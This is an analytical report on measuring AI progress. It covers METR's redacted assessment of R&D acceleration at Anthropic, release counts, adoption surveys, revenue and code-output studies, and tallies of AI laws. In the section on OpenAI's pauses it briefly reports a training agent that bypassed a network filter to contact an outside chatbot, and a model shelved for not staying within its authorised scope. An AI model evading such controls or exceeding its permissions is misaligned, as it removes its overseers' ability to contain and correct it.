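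### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The figure of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the set-up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free AI usage, which it used mostly for data analysis.

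The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, code output and staff surveys. They did not test the unreleased models, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they neither requested nor received access to them. To put public and private models on one timeline, METR could use the day a model became available to most employees.

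METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explanatory page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic combines these with Epoch's public data, but few scores connect the two sets, so a model's AECI score can't be compared with its public ECI score. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits a line with one bend, as Epoch does.

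AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The forum comment gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR's explanation that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

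Overall, METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That baseline starts at about the time Epoch's public index began rising faster, so the new speed-up comes on top of the 2024 acceleration. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade, and most but not all of the team shared it. METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the judgement.

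| Estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

### Why the confidence interval is too narrow

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the shape of the scale. Brinsa notes that when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

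The objection about the vertical axis applies to this data. If the pace changed suddenly, the ratio of the slopes just before and just after the break would be the same on any smooth scale. But METR's slopes are averages over 19 months before the change and a year after it, and the value of an index point can drift over such long periods. The AECI evidence passes the noise test fairly well but does not clearly pass the scale test on its own, which is one reason METR also bases its judgement on interviews, surveys and internal training data.

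The ratio of 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny gives two interpretations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case some of the later rise is a correction and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the other companies' scores are misleading and 1.9 may be accurate. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, and a normal pace looks like a speed-up when compared with a slow baseline.

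Some of the gain could also be a one-off jump from Mythos, Anthropic's new and largest family of models. Anthropic gained 29 points over the past year, compared with the 15 it would have gained at the old rate. If 5 of those 29 points were a single jump from Mythos, the remaining 24 would be 1.6 times the old rate. The forum comment's version of METR's chart, redrawn with both a jump and a new slope, gives a similar figure, with the new slope 1.63 times the slope before Mythos. METR's data from the newer internal models make a jump alone look unlikely.

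The estimate could also be too low, because Anthropic may be closer to automating parts of its research than METR could establish. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because compute did not start growing faster. Steady growth in compute can still explain much of the steady part of the trend.

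The main remaining explanations for the acceleration are AI assistance and hiring. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

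If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI's added contribution the pace would be 1.2 times the baseline. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, not 2. At the ends of METR's range, where the pace rose by a factor of 1.3 or 3, the multiplier would be 1.2 or 2.1, respectively. AI already gave some help during the baseline period, so its total effect is probably a little larger.

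Most of that effect comes from AI assisting people. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that this may change. METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck in compute, data or ideas that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

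### Conclusions without most of the evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted material.

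Readers can refit the AECI chart, as the forum comment does, but they can't check the 80% attributed to AI or the absence of bottlenecks in the same way. Those two findings matter most for predicting whether the pace will keep rising.

Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the full case is stronger than the one METR was allowed to publish. That may be so, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine them. The redacted material may have influenced METR's judgement without being conclusive.

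Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a problem for anyone measuring pace in order to limit it, because a full account of why one company sped up would be useful to every competitor. The risk of helping competitors is a weaker reason to withhold the material from a government or from a second evaluator bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should obtain the full report.

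Other features of the arrangement limited METR's independence. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. METR notes that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions. By contrast, the companies in METR's earlier review of several developers, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had no right to approve the industry-wide publication.

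### Has Anthropic passed its own threshold?

Anthropic's twofold threshold for acceleration comes from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the July 2026 version compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. To meet the threshold, the company must observe or expect a doubling of that rate, and automated research must be a plausible cause.

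The company's public August 2026 Risk Report stated that AI was making research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was a speedup factor just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

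"Not yet by a factor of 2" is consistent with both 1.97 and 1.2, and a reader could not tell which was meant. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

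Later statements placed Anthropic closer to the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. In its IPO prospectus at the start of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already crossed it.

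The disagreement is partly about the baseline. Suppose AECI now grows by 29 points a year. That is 1.9 times the average earlier rate of 15 points. The policy requires a comparison with the *fastest* sustained rate, and if Anthropic once sustained 18 points a year, the factor is 1.6. The August statement compares the pace of research with what it would be without AI, and METR's October estimates imply a factor of roughly 1.7 on that measure. The same data can therefore place Anthropic close to the threshold or some way below it, depending on the baseline.

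Better data might not settle the question either. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can say with confidence whether the company's pace has doubled. A rule that takes effect only after the evidence clearly shows a doubling would take effect late. Because it includes the words "or expect", the policy lets the company act earlier on a forecast, but it also leaves the decision to the company's judgement. McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its pace and of where it stands against the policy.

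### Code, automation levels and staff estimates

The AECI measures what a laboratory produces. Laboratories also publish figures on how much they use AI in their work, which are easier to collect but harder to convert into a measure of pace.

The best-known measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code, meaning code that has passed review and joined the shared codebase, in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. A share cannot exceed 100%, so this series must flatten soon even if research keeps speeding up. It also doesn't measure the amount of code produced. An 80% share could mean that total output has risen fivefold, if people write as much as before, or that output is unchanged and AI writes most of what people used to write.

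Measuring the volume of merged code avoids that ambiguity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates the resulting increase in a researcher's total output. The multiple is well below eight because coding is only part of the job, but it is above two in all of his economic models. He assumes that a line of code today is as good and as concise as one written before 2025. That assumption could fail because AI models can easily produce long-winded code, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

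Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, rates how large a part Claude plays in each piece of research and development. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though leading still means working under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a new rater could change the index even if the work stayed the same. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of the company's data, in which Claude leads internal research by mid-2027 and comes near full automation by the end of that year. Six months of data are weak support for this forecast, particularly because the tasks people hand over first are probably the easiest.

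The largest figures come from employees' estimates of their own productivity. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, employees estimated that the best internal model sped up their work about 12 times. That was double the speed-up they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos in spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI at all if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay describes this as very unlikely.

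Survey questions can also mix up speed and value. Respondents to a May 2026 survey reported a median threefold gain in speed but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work (METR, 2026). If someone finishes a chart in a third of the time but would not have made it without AI, their gain in value is smaller than their gain in speed. The same respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. All three values come from one survey, in which respondents recalled the first and predicted the last, so they are not a true time series.

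In a February 2026 report, Anthropic cited a staff survey to support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but found that the evidence did not establish it. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument addressed only full automation, although research can speed up a great deal before AI takes over all of it.

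### Why a tenfold gain can be less than a doubling

The gap between employees who feel 12 times faster and a company that moves twice as fast need not mean that anyone is wrong. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up and $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes. If a 100-hour project includes 50 hours of programming and AI makes the programming ten times faster, the programming takes 5 hours. The other 50 hours remain, so the project takes 55 hours and the overall speed-up is 100/55, or about 1.8. Even if the programming took no time, the project would still take 50 hours, a speed-up of 2.

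| Speed-up of the assisted part | 25% of the work | 50% of the work | 80% of the work | 95% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 100 times | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 16.8 |

The share of work done with AI affects the overall pace more than the speed-up on that work does, until the share is very high. A twelvefold speed-up on 55% of the work would double the overall pace, so the Slack polls and METR's estimate are compatible if employees were thinking mainly of the tasks they do with AI.

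Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks. Anthropic's researchers evidently do not, since they run experiments they would once have skipped. If the mix were fixed, eight times as much code would mean eight times as much research, which nobody claims. When people shift towards tasks that now take less time, the gain is larger than the formula gives, because they choose the new mix only if they prefer it. The gain is still smaller than the growth in code, because the additional experiments were not worth a day or two of work before.

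A laboratory also doesn't speed up in proportion to its researchers. Brinsa observes that quick preparation doesn't shorten the queue for a training run, and that more experiments don't guarantee a useful result. If Todd's relation from May (staff 1.6 times as productive, progress 1.2 times as fast) also holds for larger gains, AI would have to make staff almost four times as productive to multiply the pace by 1.7. That is far below 12, but about the figure Redwood Research found hard to believe. Either AI helps Anthropic's researchers more than sceptics thought in the spring, or progress responds more strongly to their productivity than Todd assumed, or METR's estimate is too high.

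### More automation is not the same as faster progress

In September 2026, before METR published its assessment, Naam argued that a higher level of automation does not by itself show that progress is speeding up. A laboratory can report that AI writes more of its code and leads more of its projects while its models improve at the same rate as before. The automated tasks may not have been what limited research, or each further improvement may have become harder to find, so the laboratory needs more automation just to maintain its pace.

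This is correct as a point about evidence, and it applies to every input measure above. A rise in the R&D Automation Index from 1% to 26% does not establish any acceleration. An index that stayed at 26% would not establish it either, because a constant amount of help gives a constant boost. AI can keep raising the pace only if its share of the work keeps growing or its help keeps getting better.

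METR's assessment tests the argument at one company, because the AECI measures model improvement rather than the amount of automation. The pace rose, most probably by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Automation and the pace of progress therefore increased together at Anthropic, at least on well-specified tasks, and anyone who argues that automation has had no effect on the pace has to explain the increase in some other way.

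AECI growth picked up from October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of the research in February 2026, so Claude-led projects cannot have started the acceleration. The Automation Index rose most steeply after the acceleration had begun. AI assistance to human researchers may have contributed from the beginning. METR considers assistance the main way AI contributes even now, but also thinks other causes mattered a great deal in those first months.

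More recent evidence comes from real work rather than benchmarks. Naam reports that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success inside the company grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This does not contradict METR's finding, because it comes from a different company and from messier tasks, which METR explicitly excludes from its estimate. But it does make "twice as fast" a risky description of AI research in general. The most direct comparison would be the same series of real tasks from inside Anthropic, but Naam notes that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

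Amdahl's law also implies that the modest effect so far is weak evidence that the effect will stay modest. If AI speeds up the tasks it handles tenfold, raising its share of the work from 25% to 50% increases the overall pace by about 40%, while raising it from 50% to 80% almost doubles the pace. A laboratory could therefore automate a large part of its research with little visible effect on its models, then accelerate sharply as it automates the rest. Whether it does depends on whether AI can do the remaining tasks, such as choosing which experiments to run with limited computing power. Benchmark scores give the least information about these tasks.

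## Release frequency, adoption and revenue as measures of deployment

Faster research inside a laboratory changes little for anyone else until people use the resulting models. Release dates, adoption surveys and company revenue are the main public evidence of how quickly people start using them, but all three measure use only indirectly.

### Counting one company's releases under two rules

OpenAI's releases over the year are fairly easy to reconstruct because the company publishes dated lists of them. Its *Changelog* covers its developer service up to 7 August 2026, and the company also lists its larger product announcements, including those from the autumn.

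A narrow rule counts a release only when a new model becomes the most capable one that ordinary paying customers can use. A wide rule counts every language model that OpenAI offers developers under a new numbered name, including smaller, specialised and restricted versions.

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | 1 Oct–17 Nov | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Wide rule | 7 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

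The five flagships are GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The wide count is a minimum because the list of announcements may omit minor models.

The fourfold difference in the totals matters because the two series don't move together. Between the first and second quarters, the narrow count stays the same while the wide count falls by 71%, partly because GPT-5.4 came in four versions and GPT-5.5 in two.

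Previews complicate both rules. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna to a limited group on 26 June (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026) and to developers generally on 9 July. Counting models from their preview dates moves all three from the third quarter to the second. The wide count for the first three quarters then changes from 7, 2 and 8 to 7, 5 and 5, and the summer peak disappears. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* suggests that the July date also depended partly on when the US government gave its permission.

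Naming schemes also affect release counts. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI's model names have combined a number for the generation with a name for the capability tier (Sol, Terra or Luna), according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. OpenAI can update one tier without the others. It released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, so the wide rule counts two models in the same tier within a week.

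Both rules leave out other changes. Between February and early August, OpenAI's changelog lists five updates to chat models that kept their names. The wide count omits GPT-5.5 Instant because developers access it under the unnumbered name "chat-latest". On the day it released GPT-6.2, OpenAI also released a new version of Astra for Law, which its *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) describes as a "model configuration". Counting voice, image and transcription models would add at least 11 releases.

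The right counting rule depends on the purpose. Someone looking for new dangerous capabilities can mostly use the narrow count, but a company that has to retest its software whenever a model changes should also count updates released without a new name.

### How long a model stays in the lead

Epoch AI avoids the naming problem by counting how often a new model takes the lead on its capability index. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, reports that GPT-4 led for about a year and that no later model has led for much more than three months. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead had changed 17 times by June 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

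Small models and minor updates rarely affect the count of new leading models, because they rarely set records. But the count depends on competition as well as progress. Suppose two companies each release a model every four months, two months apart, and every release takes the lead. The count is then six a year. If one company falls behind and the other keeps its schedule, the count drops to three, even if the frontier rises just as fast.

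Many of the 17 changes of leader were also small. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, the frontier gained only about 2 points per change. That is within the usual error of a leading model's score, so some of the changes may not be real.

### Whether release dates reveal a pause

OpenAI slowed its own work twice in 2026, which allows a test of whether release dates reflect a slowdown. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for deployment. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

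On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 28 September, news broke that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

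The wide count shows no slowdown in September, which had four releases, the second-highest monthly total of the year. GPT-6.1 Sol came out the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. October had only one release, but May and June had none.

The narrow count is no more informative:

| Flagship | General release | Days since the previous flagship |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April | 50 |
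| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 |

The August pause falls in one of the shorter gaps between releases. The gap that contains the September pause and the shelved release is a day shorter than the one before GPT-5.6 Sol. An observer waiting for an unusually long gap would have had no signal until 19 November. That was eight weeks after the September pause began and two days after Riley (2026) reported the release of the next flagship in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*.

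Release dates miss pauses in training because models finish training well before customers get them, so a company can keep releasing earlier work during a pause. It can also hold back its largest model and continue with smaller ones. Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra arrived less than two months after OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. The dates alone cannot show whether the pause delayed new capabilities or only changed which version customers received. OpenAI's announcements signalled the pause much faster, but such announcements depend on the company's willingness to make them. To verify a pause, a regulator would need dated records of training runs.

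### What adoption surveys count

The best-known adoption series in the United States comes from a Census Bureau survey that asks employers every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used it for accounting or customer service could reasonably answer no. The new question covers "any business function", and measured adoption nearly doubled to 18%, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*.

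A chart that joined the survey's two series would show the fastest rise in adoption on record, but almost all of the rise would come from the change in the question's wording. Poleg's chart avoids this by leaving a visible break between the series. It would have been better to ask half the firms the old question and half the new one for several months, so that analysts could estimate the ratio between the answers and adjust the older figures. That adjustment would still be uncertain for the early years, when firms may have used AI for a different mix of tasks.

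AI use has grown slowly within the new series. Between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees, reaching 37% among those with 250 or more, but did not change significantly among smaller firms. Because most firms are small, the percentage of firms using AI is a poor guide to how many people work at them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year accounted for 32% of employment. That 32% includes employees who do not use AI themselves.

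The survey also asks firms about their plans, so it can serve as a modest forecasting tool. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it at the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). The next forecast may have been slightly too high. More than 20% of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, but measured use had not passed 20% by early May.

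A yes-or-no survey question cannot measure increased use by firms that already answer yes. Surveys about agents have the same limit. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) finds that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the 40% could include both a company with ten agents and one with ten thousand.

In counts of ChatGPT's weekly users, someone who asks a single question counts the same as someone who has an agent working all day. The counts also don't show which model people use. When GPT-5.6 Sol reached ChatGPT in July, it wasn't available to free users, people on the cheap Go plan or anyone not logged in, according to OpenAI's release notes. A jump in free users that month would have raised the weekly total without giving any more people access to the company's most capable model.

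### Run rates and falling prices

Todd's favourite benchmark is revenue, which he considers the hardest to game because companies pay only for what they find useful. He calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, and faster in 2025 and early 2026. He leaves out Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's.

Most published revenue figures are run rates, which take the revenue of a recent period, often a month, and scale it up to a year. Suppose a company earns $1 billion in January and grows by 20% a month. In December it earns $7.4 billion, so its run rate is $89 billion, but its revenue for the whole year is only $40 billion. If growth is steady, the run rate overstates yearly revenue but not its growth rate, because both figures grow by the same percentage. But one unusually good month distorts the run rate badly, because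 the calculation multiplies the excess by 12.

Auditors check accounts for completed periods, not run rates. For a run rate, the company chooses which month to use and which contracts to include. If it sells through a cloud provider, it may count everything the customer pays or only its own share. This choice can affect OpenAI's figures too, since its models have been available through Amazon's cloud since 1 June, according to its changelog. Audited accounts, which a company must publish to list its shares in the US, would make a more reliable series, but they appear later.

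Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, so even perfectly audited revenue would not measure use. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and $6 per million output tokens, Techzine reports. Three weeks later it cut the price by 80%. At the new price, customers would have to buy five times as many tokens to keep revenue from Luna the same. If they bought three times as many, revenue would fall by 40%.

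Dividing revenue by price gives a rough count of tokens, but tokens are not a stable unit of work either. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor for less than a third of the cost. Playtech reports that the price of ordinary tokens fell by 20% and the price of cached input, which the system has already processed, by 60%. With the same number and mix of tokens, the tasks would have cost at least 40% as much as before. The new model must therefore have used fewer tokens or a larger share of cached ones. A series based on tokens could then show falling use while customers completed the same number of tasks.

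### More activity, less output

Spending can also grow much faster than the work it pays for. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer publicly set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

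Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools and subtracted changes that affected all developers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the April 2026 level of use. Two stricter methods put the average gain since adoption at only 14% to 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. They think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

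At one company, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Some of the new spending replaced spending on another tool, Cursor, which the company phased out in February 2026. Still, anyone who used Anthropic's revenue from this customer to measure the customer's output would have greatly overestimated the increase.

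The pull requests did not appear to be padding. Their median size rose from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features grew faster than the total number of pull requests. But He and colleagues caution that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked software from the first line of code to its release, which comes closer to measuring final output. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared their work before and after the adoption date. The table adds up the estimated effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

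| Stage | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

The figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, because they cannot publish releases. Developers may also adopt a tool during a busy period, which would inflate the estimates. To test for this, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside a developer.

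Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the stage before it and human effort, such as reviewing code. The two are poor substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both inputs have equal weight and human effort stays constant, multiplying the earlier stage's output by $x$ multiplies the next stage's output by

$$y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

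Doubling the amount of code then raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows how a huge rise in activity can produce a modest rise in output.

The researchers also examined four app marketplaces to see whether people used the additional software. The number of new apps rose sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need more time to find them. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

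When measuring deployment, which stage of development is counted matters more than which study is used. Among the same kind of developers, commits grew by 180% and releases by 30%, so growth in one is a poor guide to growth in the other.

### Which series could measure exposure

Activity that produces little useful output can still cause harm, so the best measure of economic benefit may be the wrong measure of exposure to harm. For example, a faulty change to a program can delete data even if no customer wanted the change.

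Measures of deployment can diverge widely, as they did at the company He and colleagues studied. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so unreviewed changes increased about ninefold. An adoption survey would have counted the company as one AI user for most of that time. Reversals of earlier changes did not become a larger share of pull requests, so there was no obvious rise in faults, though reversals miss many defects.

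Some of the available series could serve as rough measures of exposure for particular kinds of incident:

| Series | Where it could help | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model releases | New faults that arrive with a model | How many people use it |
| Firms that use AI, weighted by employment | Slow trends in workplace errors | How much each firm uses it |
| Weekly users | Harmful chatbot conversations | Length of use and choice of model |
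| Revenue adjusted for prices | Total use of paid models | Free use and tokens per task |
| Pull requests with AI code | Faults in software | Private code and AI help that leaves no trace |

Pull requests are the closest measure of exposure because something can go wrong in each one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. The true share is probably higher, because code copied from a chatbot may leave no trace. Public data also miss private work. Demirer and colleagues checked their public data against GitHub's internal records for November 2025 and found that they had identified only 24% of the people using autonomous agents.

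No public series measures exposure well for agents that act outside a code repository. That would require at least three kinds of data.

Measuring hours of agent operation would distinguish a firm that tries an agent once from one that runs a thousand agents all day. But the amount an agent does in an hour varies. OpenAI's fast mode, for example, runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard service, so an agent could take more actions in the same time. Counting actions, such as commands run or messages sent, would correct for this.

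Permissions determine what an agent can damage. If a firm runs agents for 1,000 hours a month and none of them can delete files, its exposure to accidental deletion by an agent is zero. If it then allows deletion during a tenth of those hours, its exposure rises to 100 hours a month, although total use hasn't changed.

The number of separate deployments matters because copies of an agent share the same faults. A thousand copies with one faulty configuration can fail together, which is less likely with a thousand separately configured agents. Total hours would be the same in both cases, but the copies would tend to produce fewer and larger incidents.

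AI companies have some of this information. OpenAI lets customers break down their own usage by access key and, since June, see which requests its safety system has blocked. It could publish monthly totals of requests and tool use by model without identifying anyone. Permissions are harder to track because customers often grant them in their own systems, where the AI company can't see them. The use of open-weight models is even harder to track, since people can run them on their own machines with no central record.

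## Counting laws and rules as a measure of governance change

The speed at which governments make rules about AI is hard to measure. Most indicators count laws, which gives a law that sets up a study group the same weight as one that lets a regulator fine a company.

### What the counts cover

The policy chapter of the AI Index, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), tracks several kinds of activity:

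| Count | Earlier year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws in G20 countries | 0 (2016) | 11 |
| AI laws in US states | fewer than 10 (2020) | 150 |
| US federal AI regulations | 1 (2016) | 58 |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress | 5 (2017) | 102 |

The number of witnesses who testify about AI is a measure of attention, as is the number of times legislators mention AI, which Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025) analysed. Attention can fall while lawmaking increases. Congress heard 131 witnesses on AI in 2023 and 102 in 2025, while the number of state AI laws roughly tripled.

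Bill counts measure what legislators want to do, but most bills fail. MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for its clients, reports in *2025 State of State AI Policy* that state legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and passed 144. Counting laws instead of bills can reverse how states rank. AEI's *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later* reports that, on the five most common topics, New York considered 76 bills and passed few, while Texas considered 41 and passed more than a quarter.

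None of these series includes technical standards, which describe how to meet a legal duty, or AI companies' own safety policies, though both affect what developers do.

### Why trackers of the same laws disagree

Stanford HAI counts a state law if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". Anyone can repeat that search, but it misses laws that regulate, for example, "automated decision systems" without using the phrase, and it includes laws that mention AI only in passing. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) defines AI laws broadly by subject, including those on facial recognition, self-driving vehicles, study groups and subsidies for AI investment.

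*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) gives totals from the Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU), which counts laws about data centres separately. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* gives a fourth figure, about 100 measures in 38 states.

| Source | State AI laws, 2024 | State AI laws, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 131 (previous edition) | 150 |
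| MultiState | 99 | 144 |
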